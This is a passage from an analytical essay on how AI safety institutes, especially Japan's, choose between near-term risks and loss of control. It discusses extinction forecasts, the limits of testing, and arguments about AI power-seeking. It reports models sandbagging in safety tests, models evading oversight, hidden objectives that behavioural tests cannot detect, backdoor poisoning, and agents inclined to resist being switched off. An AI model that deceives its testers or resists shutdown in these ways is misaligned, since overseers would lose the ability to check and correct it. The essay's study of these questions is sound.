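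Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, gives 10–20%. Some of the people listed are estimating the risk of extinction alone, while others include any permanent loss of human control. They also make different assumptions about how AI will develop and how governments and companies will respond.

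In a September 2026 post, a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10% (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The journalist Amanda Shendruk objected that such a figure sounds scientific although no data support it (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Shendruk herself quotes the words "within the next decade" and then restates them as "by 2030", which shows how easily these figures change in retelling.

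*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to take part in surveys, and that different wordings can produce very different answers. Researchers' forecasts also change quickly. In a 2022 survey, the median researcher expected AI to match human abilities by 2060; a year later, the median was 2047. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, argues that surveys of probabilities hide how uncertain scientists are and how much their views differ.

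Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. If the forecasters agreed on the pace of progress, their forecasts might be much closer, but they would still disagree about how people would react. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

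Researchers will eventually be able to answer some of these questions. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, people can investigate it and see which forecasters were right. A forecast of extinction can be proved wrong if the deadline passes, but nobody would be alive to confirm that it was right.

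This is also a reason to be cautious about the AI models' forecasts. One model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, but researchers can score a benchmark only on questions that already have answers. A good record on those questions is some reason to take the model seriously, though it doesn't show that the model can judge a disaster unlike anything in its training data. The four models also disagreed, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

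*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that governments should still consider subjective estimates when they set priorities, because no objective figure exists. That seems right, since a risk can be large even if nobody can measure it. But the argument is addressed to ministers, who have to make decisions under uncertainty anyway. A laboratory that spent a year collecting more opinions would probably produce another estimate that half of the experts reject, while a year of work on poisoning could produce a result that experts on both sides would accept.

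### What a test of warning signs can show

A laboratory can study extinction risk without observing an extinction, by testing for warning signs such as a model copying itself. The UK AI Security Institute also plans to test whether a model could hide security flaws in an AI company's own software without human monitors noticing. Tests like these have defined criteria for success and failure, as the poisoning experiment did.

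The reply is a good one, and it means that testability can't fully explain why a body would ignore loss of control. It explains much better why a body would avoid putting a number on extinction. An ability is only one link in a chain. For a simple version of the disaster, the probability would be

P(disaster) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(not stopped, if it tries) × P(kills everyone, if not stopped)

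If a test proves that a model has the ability, the first term is 1. Someone who sets each of the other three terms at 0.1 will then put the risk at 0.1%, while someone who sets each at 0.5 will put it at 12.5%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 125 even though they accept the same test result.

Researchers can gather some evidence about the second and third terms by watching models in simulations, but a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the latest International AI Safety Report points to evidence of some models "sandbagging", or doing worse than they could, during safety tests.

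*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective. In these tests, people give a model tasks and study its outputs, and a model that conceals an objective throughout will produce the same record as a model that never had one. The tests can still show that a model has an ability, and they are often good enough to check for narrow faults such as bias.

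The effect on a regulator can be worked out with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass, if the model has a hidden objective) ÷ P(pass, if it has none)

Suppose the regulator initially puts the chance that a model has a hidden objective at 10%, and suppose models without one always pass the test. If the test catches nine out of ten models that have one, a pass reduces the chance to about 1%. If every model with a hidden objective can recognise the test and behave well throughout, the chance stays at 10% after a pass, however many more tests of the same kind the regulator runs.

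Real models don't conceal things this well. Researchers have caught some of them underperforming or trying to avoid oversight, so the tests give some information, and a failed test can be alarming evidence. The argument matters most when a model passes, because a pass should reassure people less as models become better at recognising tests.

Seth and Sankarapu want testers to also examine what happens inside a model. They cite an experiment in which "linear probes", simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The probes needed access to the model's internals, which outside testers don't usually get. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that methods for reading internals aren't yet mature enough to settle the matter on their own.

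Their argument applies to data poisoning too. In the 250-document experiment, the researchers knew the trigger because they had chosen it. A government tester who receives a finished model from a company doesn't know the trigger, and could try a million phrases without finding it. Proving that a commercial model contains no backdoor is therefore much like proving that it has no hidden objective. But poisoning is easy to study because researchers can create examples whenever they like and use them to find out which defences work.

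Of the government schemes that Seth and Sankarapu compared in detail, Singapore's AI Verify came closest to matching its claims to the evidence outside testers can get. It breaks broad principles into specific tests and questions, but it doesn't determine whether a model is deceptive or has hidden objectives. The comparison suggests that a body can make its statements more reliable by asking narrower questions, but this leaves out some of the most serious ones.

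Seth and Sankarapu also suspect that governments are drifting towards whatever is easiest to test. They think pressure to release products quickly, competition between countries and the convenience of behavioural tests all contribute. Once a government accepts such tests as proof of safety, later rules are likely to copy that standard. They present this as a reasonable expectation and don't claim to have proved the cause.

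### What the international network agreed in February 2026

The international network of national bodies has concentrated on how to run a good test. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members set out eight points of agreement, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they begin, and publish enough detail for others to repeat it. They should choose whether to measure a model's best performance or how it performs in ordinary use. They should check their results for mistakes, for instance by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain the results are.

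The members also agreed that reports should describe each evaluation separately and explain the main findings in language non-specialists can follow. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

All eight points are about method. A government that worries about extinction and one that finds the idea absurd could both accept them, which probably helped ten very different members to agree. The poisoning experiment would easily satisfy most of the list. A test of self-copying could too, so the agreement doesn't stop anyone from working on loss of control. An estimate of the chance of extinction would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that others can repeat the work, because they could repeat it only in the weak sense of asking the same people again.

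The American centre, which hosted the San Diego meeting, described the agreement more cautiously as a "preliminary consensus" and said it would keep arguing for American interests and for "gold-standard measurement science" (NIST, 2026). Members were still discussing the difficulties of testing AI agents when they met in Seoul later in the year, according to the AI Security Institute (2026).

The members left several questions open, including what to test first when time and money are short, and how much to publish about methods that could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. They also could not settle whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are accounts of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. The account for poisoning is short: someone corrupts the data, the model misbehaves, and whoever relies on it suffers. An account of extinction would have to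 cover everything from a model's first attempt to copy itself to the failure of every human effort to stop it. Some participants pointed out that evaluations don't always measure risk, since a benchmark may only show how well a model does a task. A body can therefore follow all the agreed advice and publish an excellent measurement without saying what danger, if any, the result implies.

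## How do a body's host, powers and staff steer its choice of risks?

In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office, which coordinates the country's AI policy, reported that the national AI Safety Institute had produced only guides for companies because it was short of staff and money. In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (内閣府, 2026), a plan for strengthening the institute, officials wrote that it lacked the researchers and equipment to build its own tests. They also found that it did not analyse AI systems for backdoors, or check whether someone had designed a system to malfunction or to steer users' beliefs.

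Laboratory work on data poisoning means looking for backdoors, and Japan's institute didn't have the staff for that either. A shortage of staff therefore leads a body to write documents instead of running experiments, but it doesn't lead the body to choose poisoning over extinction. Other pressures determine what the documents are about.

### Japan's institute in 2026

Japan's government set up its AI safety institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to the industry ministry and the Digital Agency. By March 2026 the institute had about 30 staff, some of whom also had jobs at the IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute. The Cabinet Office put the institute's funding at ¥380 million, from a supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, and compared this with the £100 million (about ¥20 billion) that Britain's institute started with.

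The Japan AI Safety Institute's annual report of March 2026 defines AI safety as keeping AI safe and fair to reduce risks to society "arising from the use of AI", protecting privacy, securing AI systems against weaknesses and attacks, and making the systems open enough for others to verify. The risks to society can be physical, psychological or economic. The definition doesn't exclude catastrophe, since a disaster that killed millions would count as a physical risk. But the phrase "arising from the use of AI" fits fraud or a faulty medical device better than it fits an AI system that nobody can control.

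The Japan AI Safety Institute has two levels of supervision, according to an overview it published in July 2026. A council under the Cabinet Office sets government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under the institute's director assesses projects. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work, including the ministries for defence, health, transport and agriculture, along with five research and technology organisations.

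In its annual report, the institute says that AI specialists are scarce everywhere and that civil-service rules limit what it can offer them. It calls itself a "virtual organization" because its members belong to separate bodies with different rules and systems for handling information. It says this structure, along with several layers of governance, makes it hard to respond "flexibly and promptly".

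These complaints are about speed and hiring, and the institute doesn't claim that its supervisors keep it away from any particular risk. Still, having so many supervisors probably affects its choice of subjects. The agriculture, health and transport ministries can all use a guide to checking data, but it is less clear which of them would sponsor a study of AI agents that evade oversight.

One of the institute's two publications closest to data poisoning is a guidebook on managing the quality of data for AI systems, which reached version 1.01 in December 2025. The institute links the need for this work to Japan's AI guidelines for business, under which developers should check their training data for personal data, confidential information and copyrighted material. Its interest in data quality therefore comes at least partly from privacy and copyright law. Careless mistakes can also lower a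 dataset's quality, as deliberate poisoning does.

The other publication is the guide to known attacks, which the Japan AI Safety Institute published in Japanese in March 2025 and expanded in an English paper, *Securing AI Systems*, that June. A diagram of such attacks in the institute's 2026 slides marks eleven kinds, including data poisoning, "sponge" attacks and "rowhammer" attacks. A sponge attack feeds a system inputs that make it waste computing power, and a rowhammer attack reads the same part of a computer's memory so rapidly that nearby data changes.

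The institute compiled its guide from academic papers and other publications. Security specialists often work this way, and a company planning a red-teaming exercise can use the guide as a checklist. But such a guide can include only attacks that somebody has already described, so the institute would be following other people's work on how an AI system might escape human control.

Its partners' research doesn't cover loss of control either. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists 20 projects at the five organisations, and none of their titles refers to loss of control. In one project, researchers at the National Institute of Informatics wrote 1,800 pairs of sensitive questions and safe answers for training and testing language models. Some concern "ore-ore" fraud, in which a caller pretends to be a relative who urgently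 needs money. This work on misuse is useful, and a foreign test might well miss such fraud.

The Cabinet Office observed that the institute could not direct these organisations' research and used what they produced. The institute had supplied that dataset, including the fraud questions, to other countries under its own name. It had also published an automatic testing tool that NEC, a Japanese technology company, and others had built under contract. When a body gets most of its research from other organisations, their reasons for choosing a subject also shape what it works on.

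### What the institute plans to do with more people

In December 2025, Japan's government decided to greatly expand its AI safety institute. The country's first national AI plan called for roughly doubling the staff at once. Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, the same as Britain's institute, and a supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times the earlier sum. The Cabinet Office plans for 60 staff in the fiscal year that began in April 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

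If a shortage of resources explains the institute's choice of work, its plans should change as the money arrives, and they have changed substantially. The timetable includes tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, which is a catastrophic risk. The institute also plans to test new models for serious misuse, starting with language models, then agents and robots. By July 2026 its organisation chart included an evaluation and research team, though none of its six teams had that name in March.

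The timetable does not mention loss of control, although it allows for the arrival of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do) by fiscal 2028. Funding seems to have moved the institute from guidance to work on misuse, but so far no further. Events may also have contributed to this shift. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out a spying campaign, with people doing only 10–20% of the work. The Cabinet Office's plan devotes a full page to the case.

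The recruitment also suggests that old priorities survive. In early 2026 the Cabinet Office asked other ministries to lend the institute 13 officials. Five were to work on data quality, certification, and safety guidelines for fields such as healthcare and robotics. Three were for security and defence matters, three for running the organisation, one for foreign relations, and one for a survey of how people use AI. The institute was hiring researchers separately, so these posts show only what the ministries expected their own people to do.

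Higher pay would help safety bodies recruit, and Japan's ruling party has asked for salaries above the civil-service scale. But Britain's institute has brought leading technical specialists into government while paying less than AI companies do, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

An engineer at one of the Japanese institute's contractors doubts that money is the main problem. In *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, a post from August 2026, the engineer describes spending about two months with the institute and the Cabinet Office on tests of frontier models. The engineer blames red tape, a rigid research agenda and the lack of a clear speciality to attract talented researchers to Japan. Singapore, by comparison, has become known for checking AI systems that companies already use. This is one person's experience, and the engineer's employer has a commercial interest in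 testing, but the institute itself makes much the same complaint about slow and complicated administration.

### Why the host agency matters

Japan's industry ministry wants companies to use more AI. *AISIへの期待* (齊藤, 2026), a Cabinet Office official's talk to the business working group of Japan's AI Safety Institute, began with how far Japan is behind in AI use and investment. In Japan, 27% of individuals had used generative AI in 2024, compared with 70% in the United States and 81% in China. Private investment in AI that year was $0.93 billion in Japan and $109 billion in the United States.

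To officials who see these figures, safety is partly a way to reassure cautious customers. Under the Cabinet Office's plan, the institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Transformer's *Japan’s unusual approach to AI policy* traces the same attitude to an ageing population and an expected shortage of almost 800,000 IT workers by 2030. A good safety guide may persuade a hospital manager who is nervous about chatbots to buy one, but a paper about human extinction, however sound, is unlikely to.

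The institute's other work fits this purpose. More than 30 organisations have joined its working group on business uses, which has subgroups for robotics, healthcare, data quality and certification. Its guide for chief AI officers is meant to help companies get the best return on AI while controlling the risks. In its work on certification, the institute says it wants a "winning scenario for Japan".

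The American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that government agencies develop a culture, by which he meant a settled view among staff of what the important work is. Staff tend to put less effort into tasks outside that view, even when the law requires them. One of his examples was the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public power company whose engineers were proud of producing cheap electricity and paid less attention to the environmental damage.

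Something similar may have happened at NIST, which houses the American body. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new institute. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from people's ratings of their answers. He had estimated a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die.

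According to VentureBeat's unnamed sources, the staff feared for NIST's objectivity and objected to Christiano's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the distant future. They also complained that managers had rushed the appointment. The Department of Commerce made Christiano the institute's head of AI safety in April anyway.

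The dispute is weak evidence about NIST as a whole, because the sources were anonymous, nobody published a count of the unhappy staff, and a rushed appointment can annoy people whatever they think about extinction. It does show how a measurement agency's habits could discourage work on extinction risk. NIST's authority depends on companies trusting its measurements even when they dislike its conclusions, so its scientists had reason to worry about a colleague known for a forecast that nobody can check. Those habits had limited influence in this case, since political leaders overruled the objectors.

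An institute's remit can include loss of control even when its host has commercial interests. South Korea's institute belongs to a research organisation for electronics and telecommunications, but the government wrote AI that evades human oversight into its remit. Japan's government gave its institute a broad definition and let the host interpret it according to its own priorities.

### Results that a supervisor can see

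Wilson also sorted agencies by whether their managers can observe outputs, which are the work that staff do each day, and outcomes, which are the changes that this work makes in the world. Wilson named each of the four combinations, and the last column below applies them to AI safety.

| Wilson's type | Can managers see the work? | Can they see its results? | Example from government | Similar work in AI safety |
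|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Collecting taxes | Removing a planted backdoor from a test model |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Inspecting workplaces for health risks | Writing a guide to data quality |
| Craft | No | Yes | Building dams at remote sites | Finding a flaw that a company then confirms |
| Coping | No | No | Diplomacy | Persuading a company in private to take a distant risk seriously |

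Wilson argued that managers who can't see results tend to watch procedures and count activities. Japan's institute is largely procedural in this sense. Its supervisors can see that it has published a guide, but they can hardly tell whether a company avoided an accident because of it.

The Japanese industry ministry's spending plan for the AI Safety Institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (経済産業省, 2026), is ultimately meant to increase private investment in AI. By March 2027, the institute and its contractors should produce one guide to AI systems, one tool for assessing the risks of the newest systems, three datasets and one evaluation program, and design a scheme for certifying AI systems. The ministry set no target for reducing accidents, which would have been much harder to measure.

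This kind of supervision can affect which of two risks a body chooses to work on. Suppose a safety body can afford only one of two projects that cost the same.

Project A deals with a fault that will cost companies £100 million. It has a 90% chance of cutting the loss by 10%. Its expected value, meaning the average benefit if the body could run the project many times, is

0.9 × 10% × £100 million = £9 million

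Project B deals with a catastrophe that would cost £10 trillion and has a probability p of happening. The project would reduce that probability by 1% of itself, so that a 1% chance would become a 0.99% chance. Its expected value is

1% × p × £10 trillion = £100 billion × p

The two projects are worth the same when p is £9 million ÷ £100 billion, or 0.009%, which is about one chance in 11,000. If the catastrophe is more likely than this, B is worth more. If p is 1%, B is worth £1 billion, more than a hundred times as much as A.

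Nobody would see the benefit of B, though. With p at 1%, there is no catastrophe 99% of the time without the project and 99.01% of the time with it, so an auditor who later sees that no catastrophe happened learns almost nothing about whether the project worked. A gives the head of the body a 90% chance of being able to show ministers a smaller loss. If ministers judge the body by results they can see, its head will choose A even when everyone involved accepts the figures for B.

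The figures for B are also much easier to get wrong. Engineers can check the estimate for A against past faults, but the 1% reduction assumed for B is a guess. If the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, p has to exceed 9% before B is worth more than A. A supervisor who prefers A may therefore have a good reason to distrust the estimate for B. But a supervisor who judges by visible results will favour A even without such a reason.

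Nobody can see a prevented catastrophe, but a government can partly avoid this problem by counting finished tests, such as tests of whether a model copies itself. A minister could put Britain's self-replication benchmark in an annual report as easily as a guide to data quality. Wilson's account explains why supervisors count products, but not why Japan's ministry chose to count guides and datasets for business. The ministry's interest in AI investment explains that choice better.

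### Legal powers and companies' goodwill

A body without legal powers has to keep AI companies willing to work with it, so it might plausibly avoid work that could embarrass them, such as a report that a company's model could escape human control. Britain is a clear counterexample, because its institute relies on companies' goodwill and still studies loss of control.

Reliance on goodwill seems to affect what Britain's AI Security Institute asks for more than what it studies. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. It calls for new controls but adds that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Some AI companies also discuss loss of control openly, so a government body that raises the subject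 does not necessarily antagonize them.

Access to the newest models is a more serious limit. A body needs them to find out what they can do, and almost all of them come from American companies. Japan's institute signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 to share information about evaluation and develop tests together. Two months later the ruling party urged that the institute become a place where AI developers worldwide send new models for testing before release. In August 2026 the contractor's engineer was still helping to build a secure environment for such tests.

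The same engineer argues that most Asian governments have little bargaining power, since they control neither the leading models nor the computing power behind them. Many have therefore concentrated on checking AI systems after companies deploy them. If this is right, the near-term focus is partly a sensible division of labour, because a country that only imports AI can still test how well a chatbot works in its own language and hospitals.

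South Korea's safety institute has a steady supply of models and regular work testing them, because domestic developers need the government's support. The government runs a competition for Korean teams to build large general-purpose models, and the engineer quotes an official from the institute who says it tests each model for performance and safety every six months. But the models aren't necessarily at the frontier, and the tests could easily become routine.

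Having no leading developer at home doesn't fully explain a near-term focus either. Britain has Google DeepMind in London, but its institute also tests American companies' models, and Britain's AI minister confirmed in October 2026 that this early access would continue (Japan Today, *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*). Any laboratory can also download open models, whose developers publish the weights. These are usually somewhat behind the best private models, but researchers can use them to study deception or self-copying. Japan's institute had this option even before it had an agreement with Anthropic, but it lacked the people to do the work.

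### Short terms and changing priorities

Japan's ministries were to lend the institute 13 officials for only one or two years. That is long enough to finish a guide, but it is a short time to learn how to test for loss of control, build a benchmark and find out whether the results mean anything. An official who expects to return to the transport ministry in 2027 also has a reason to choose work that ministry will value.

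Ministers have short horizons too, but they don't always favour small risks. They tend to pick whatever is urgent, which in 2026 included a potentially catastrophic misuse risk. The Japanese government began to revise its national AI plan only six months after adopting it. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that the June 2026 draft stressed the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in mind. A long-term research programme might have responded more slowly.

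Frequent political attention can also stop a body from choosing for itself. By November 2026 the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its staff were reporting to the White House, an arrangement that had raised concerns about the centre's independence. Staff in that position might do excellent work on immediate threats that worry the White House, but they would find it harder to spend five years on a problem that only they think is serious.

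### Is Japanese culture a better explanation?

Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo and a director of the AI Alignment Network, has a different account of why Japan says little about existential risk. Four of Yamakawa's reasons concern culture and habits of government:

- Polytheistic traditions and friendly robots in anime encourage people to see AI as a partner, so they underestimate the danger.
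- People practise *sontaku*, which means guessing what superiors want and acting on it, so they hesitate to raise unwelcome risks.
- People prefer to discuss particular situations, such as a proposed regulation, rather than abstract dangers.
- The government's flexible style of regulation, which it calls "agile governance", tends to delay action on distant risks.

Yamakawa adds that many people don't realise how fast AI is advancing, and that a risk as large as extinction is hard to take in. Most of the debate is in English. Other countries also expect little of Japan in this field, which gives it less reason to take part.

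These are Yamakawa's considered opinions, not backed by a survey or a comparison between countries. They are worth taking seriously because Yamakawa has spent years trying to interest Japanese colleagues in the subject. The institutional explanation has stronger evidence, since the government itself wrote that a lack of people and money had limited the institute to making guides. But that is still an opinion about causes, and the officials who gave it were arguing for a larger institute.

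Several of Yamakawa's points fit the institute's behaviour. In its annual report, the institute rejects treating AI safety as "an abstract philosophy" and promises methods that people can put into practice. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, from the American think tank CSIS, also links Japan's preference for voluntary rules to its culture and social background. But Michelle Donelan made a similar promise in 2023 for Britain's institute, which went on to study loss of control. A preference for practical work can therefore lead to either a data-quality guide or a test of whether an AI can copy itself.

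Other points fit Yamakawa's description less well. The institute publishes in English and works regularly with foreign bodies, so language can't be much of a barrier for its specialists. The Cabinet Office has put AGI on its timetable, so at least some officials have thought about it. *Sontaku* should make a junior body reluctant to criticise the arrangements above it, yet the institute publicly complained about its layers of governance. The description may still fit ordinary citizens better than it fits these specialists.

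The speed of the change in 2026 also counts against culture as the main cause of the institute's earlier work. Between December and April, the budget changed and tests for biological weapons entered the plan, while religious traditions and attitudes to robots stayed the same. Culture may do more to explain why the government still hasn't announced any work on loss of control, even though it now has more money, an interest in frontier models and a timetable that includes AGI. That is roughly what Yamakawa would expect, although a ministry that wants to promote AI might leave out the subject for its own reasons.

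### The same pattern in Africa

If Japanese culture were the main cause, the near-term focus should be weaker in countries with very different traditions. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) allows a comparison with Africa. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from ten African governments and the African Union, from 2023 to 2026. It also rates the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union on their tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety.

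AI risks can be divided into "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime, and "structural" ones. Structural risks include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, weaker human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. The structural category therefore includes loss of control but is much broader.

All 14 strategies scored high for development. Six scored low for safety, and the safety concerns the strategies raised were overwhelmingly about near-term risks. A country's written strategy could also put more emphasis on safety than its politicians did in public. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high for safety, but its public statements scored low.

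Iluobe and Selvan partly accept the explanation that governments short of money for health, schools and electricity treat AI safety as a luxury. But they point out that disinformation and intrusive surveillance are already harming Africans, so AI safety can't wait until countries are richer. They also suspect that technology companies influence which problems governments notice.

Their other, more practical explanation is that existing laws and regulators already deal with problems like privacy violations and disinformation. Officials can identify the victims, who can put pressure on politicians. A deepfake may even harm the politician personally. When power slowly passes to a few foreign companies, it is much harder to name a victim or to say which ministry should act.

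The study is limited evidence about causes because it rated the documents by judgement and didn't compare the ratings with budgets or staff numbers. A shortage of money alone doesn't explain the ratings well either, since Nigeria's strategy scored high for safety while that of Egypt, a richer country per person, scored low. The study also covers governments in general. Kenya is the only African member of the international network, so most of these countries have no national AI safety body whose host or staff could explain the ratings.

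Comparing Japan with other countries is informative because governments from Morocco to Zambia also favour near-term risks, without Japan's polytheism, its anime or an institute like its own. Familiar laws and identifiable victims could explain the preference in all of them. In Japan, these pressures reached a 30-person institute through a dozen ministries, most of which already had laws to apply and complaints to answer.

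## Why has talk of extinction been seen as unserious, and is that fair?

Critics of talk about human extinction from AI mainly object that the scenarios are speculative, that discussing them distracts people from present harms, that the warnings work as advertising for AI companies, and that the worry comes from a narrow movement. Only the first objection bears on whether the danger is real. Discussing a real danger could still distract people from other problems, and companies could still profit from warnings that are true.

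Critics are right that nobody has shown, step by step, how AI would kill everyone. That is a fair reason to doubt high estimates of the risk, but not to dismiss the whole subject as unserious, because a government can sensibly study a disaster it thinks unlikely.

### Is the danger only speculation?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe three ways one species has wiped out another: competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing the environment so much that it can't survive. They argue that none of these fits AI. People supply AI systems with energy and chips, so a clever system would have reason to keep people alive. It can't hunt anyone unless somebody gives it weapons, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build.

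AI could keep running without people only if the whole economy were automated, from mines to chip factories. Richards and colleagues call each major step towards such an economy a "checkpoint", where people could notice the danger and intervene. They accept that extinction by a rogue AI is possible and that some research on it is worthwhile, but they object to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

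Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that most of these checkpoints come too late. By then, a system that plans and persuades better than people do would already exist, and it might talk its developers into giving it whatever it lacked. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.) The checkpoint argument also assumes that somebody is watching for the warning signs. A national safety body is an obvious candidate for that job, so the argument is a poor reason for such a body to ignore loss of control.

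The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define "speculative" more exactly in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether its true probability is zero and further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and more measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement made today can settle how future crises will turn out.

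Catastrophic misalignment is a disaster caused by an advanced AI system that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this risk speculative. They argue that organisations don't hand important decisions to untested systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for.

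The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to classing some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority. The response to the asteroid YR4 supports this objection, because astronomers knew it might be harmless and kept measuring it until they found out. If research could show that a risk is zero, that is a reason for a laboratory to do the research. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect research to help, but they want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning measures such as stronger cybersecurity that would limit the damage from many kinds of failure.

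Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) relied more on timing. It argued that policymakers could spend most of their effort on more urgent risks because progress had slowed and AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician. That premise has not lasted. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as a reason to slow development, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The Brookings article also accepted that nobody had solved the problem of making AI do what its developers intend, and that building generally intelligent systems before then would be extremely risky. With less time available, the article's reasoning makes the problem urgent.

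How likely must a disaster be before it deserves attention? The philosopher Huw Price argues that the bar should fall as the possible harm grows (Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, blames critics of extinction talk for forgetting this). Suppose a government would act on a 1% chance of an accident that kills 800 people. The expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 800 = 8

An event with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected death toll of eight.

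Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. If a large enough harm deserves attention however unlikely it is, anyone can demand attention by imagining a worse one. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Price's point could hold even if those forecasts were badly wrong. The median AI specialist in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a probability of 3%. If that were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about one in 33,000, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

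### Would a capable AI try to take over?

The most careful recent criticism concerns the claim that advanced AI would seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes a version of the argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
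- People will have strong incentives to build them.
- Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
- Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people in ways that matter a great deal.
- This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The case for the middle steps depends on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all tend to seek it. Thorstad points out that an agent may find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad has other values and wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught. Carlsmith's argument works only if AI systems want power so much that they would accept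 the permanent defeat of humanity to get it.

People who expect such systems often cite AI that learned the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded when few tomato plants looked dry, learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see the plants. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

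Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) also make a mathematical argument. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any one of five states, one of which is being switched off. If we assign the states different values at random, being switched off gets the highest value only one time in five, so most possible agents would rather stay on. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, and conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

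Thorstad replies that agents don't get their values at random. A person could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If we ranked these four acts at random, a crime would come first three times in four, but we wouldn't conclude that a well-brought-up person has a 75% chance of being a criminal. Training is also meant to give an AI system some values rather than others, however imperfectly it works.

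Thorstad also imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If we count states in the same way, most agents should choose to enter Dreamland, which would be an easy way to make them safe. If a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same, then counting states doesn't help us much to predict what it will do when someone tries to switch it off.

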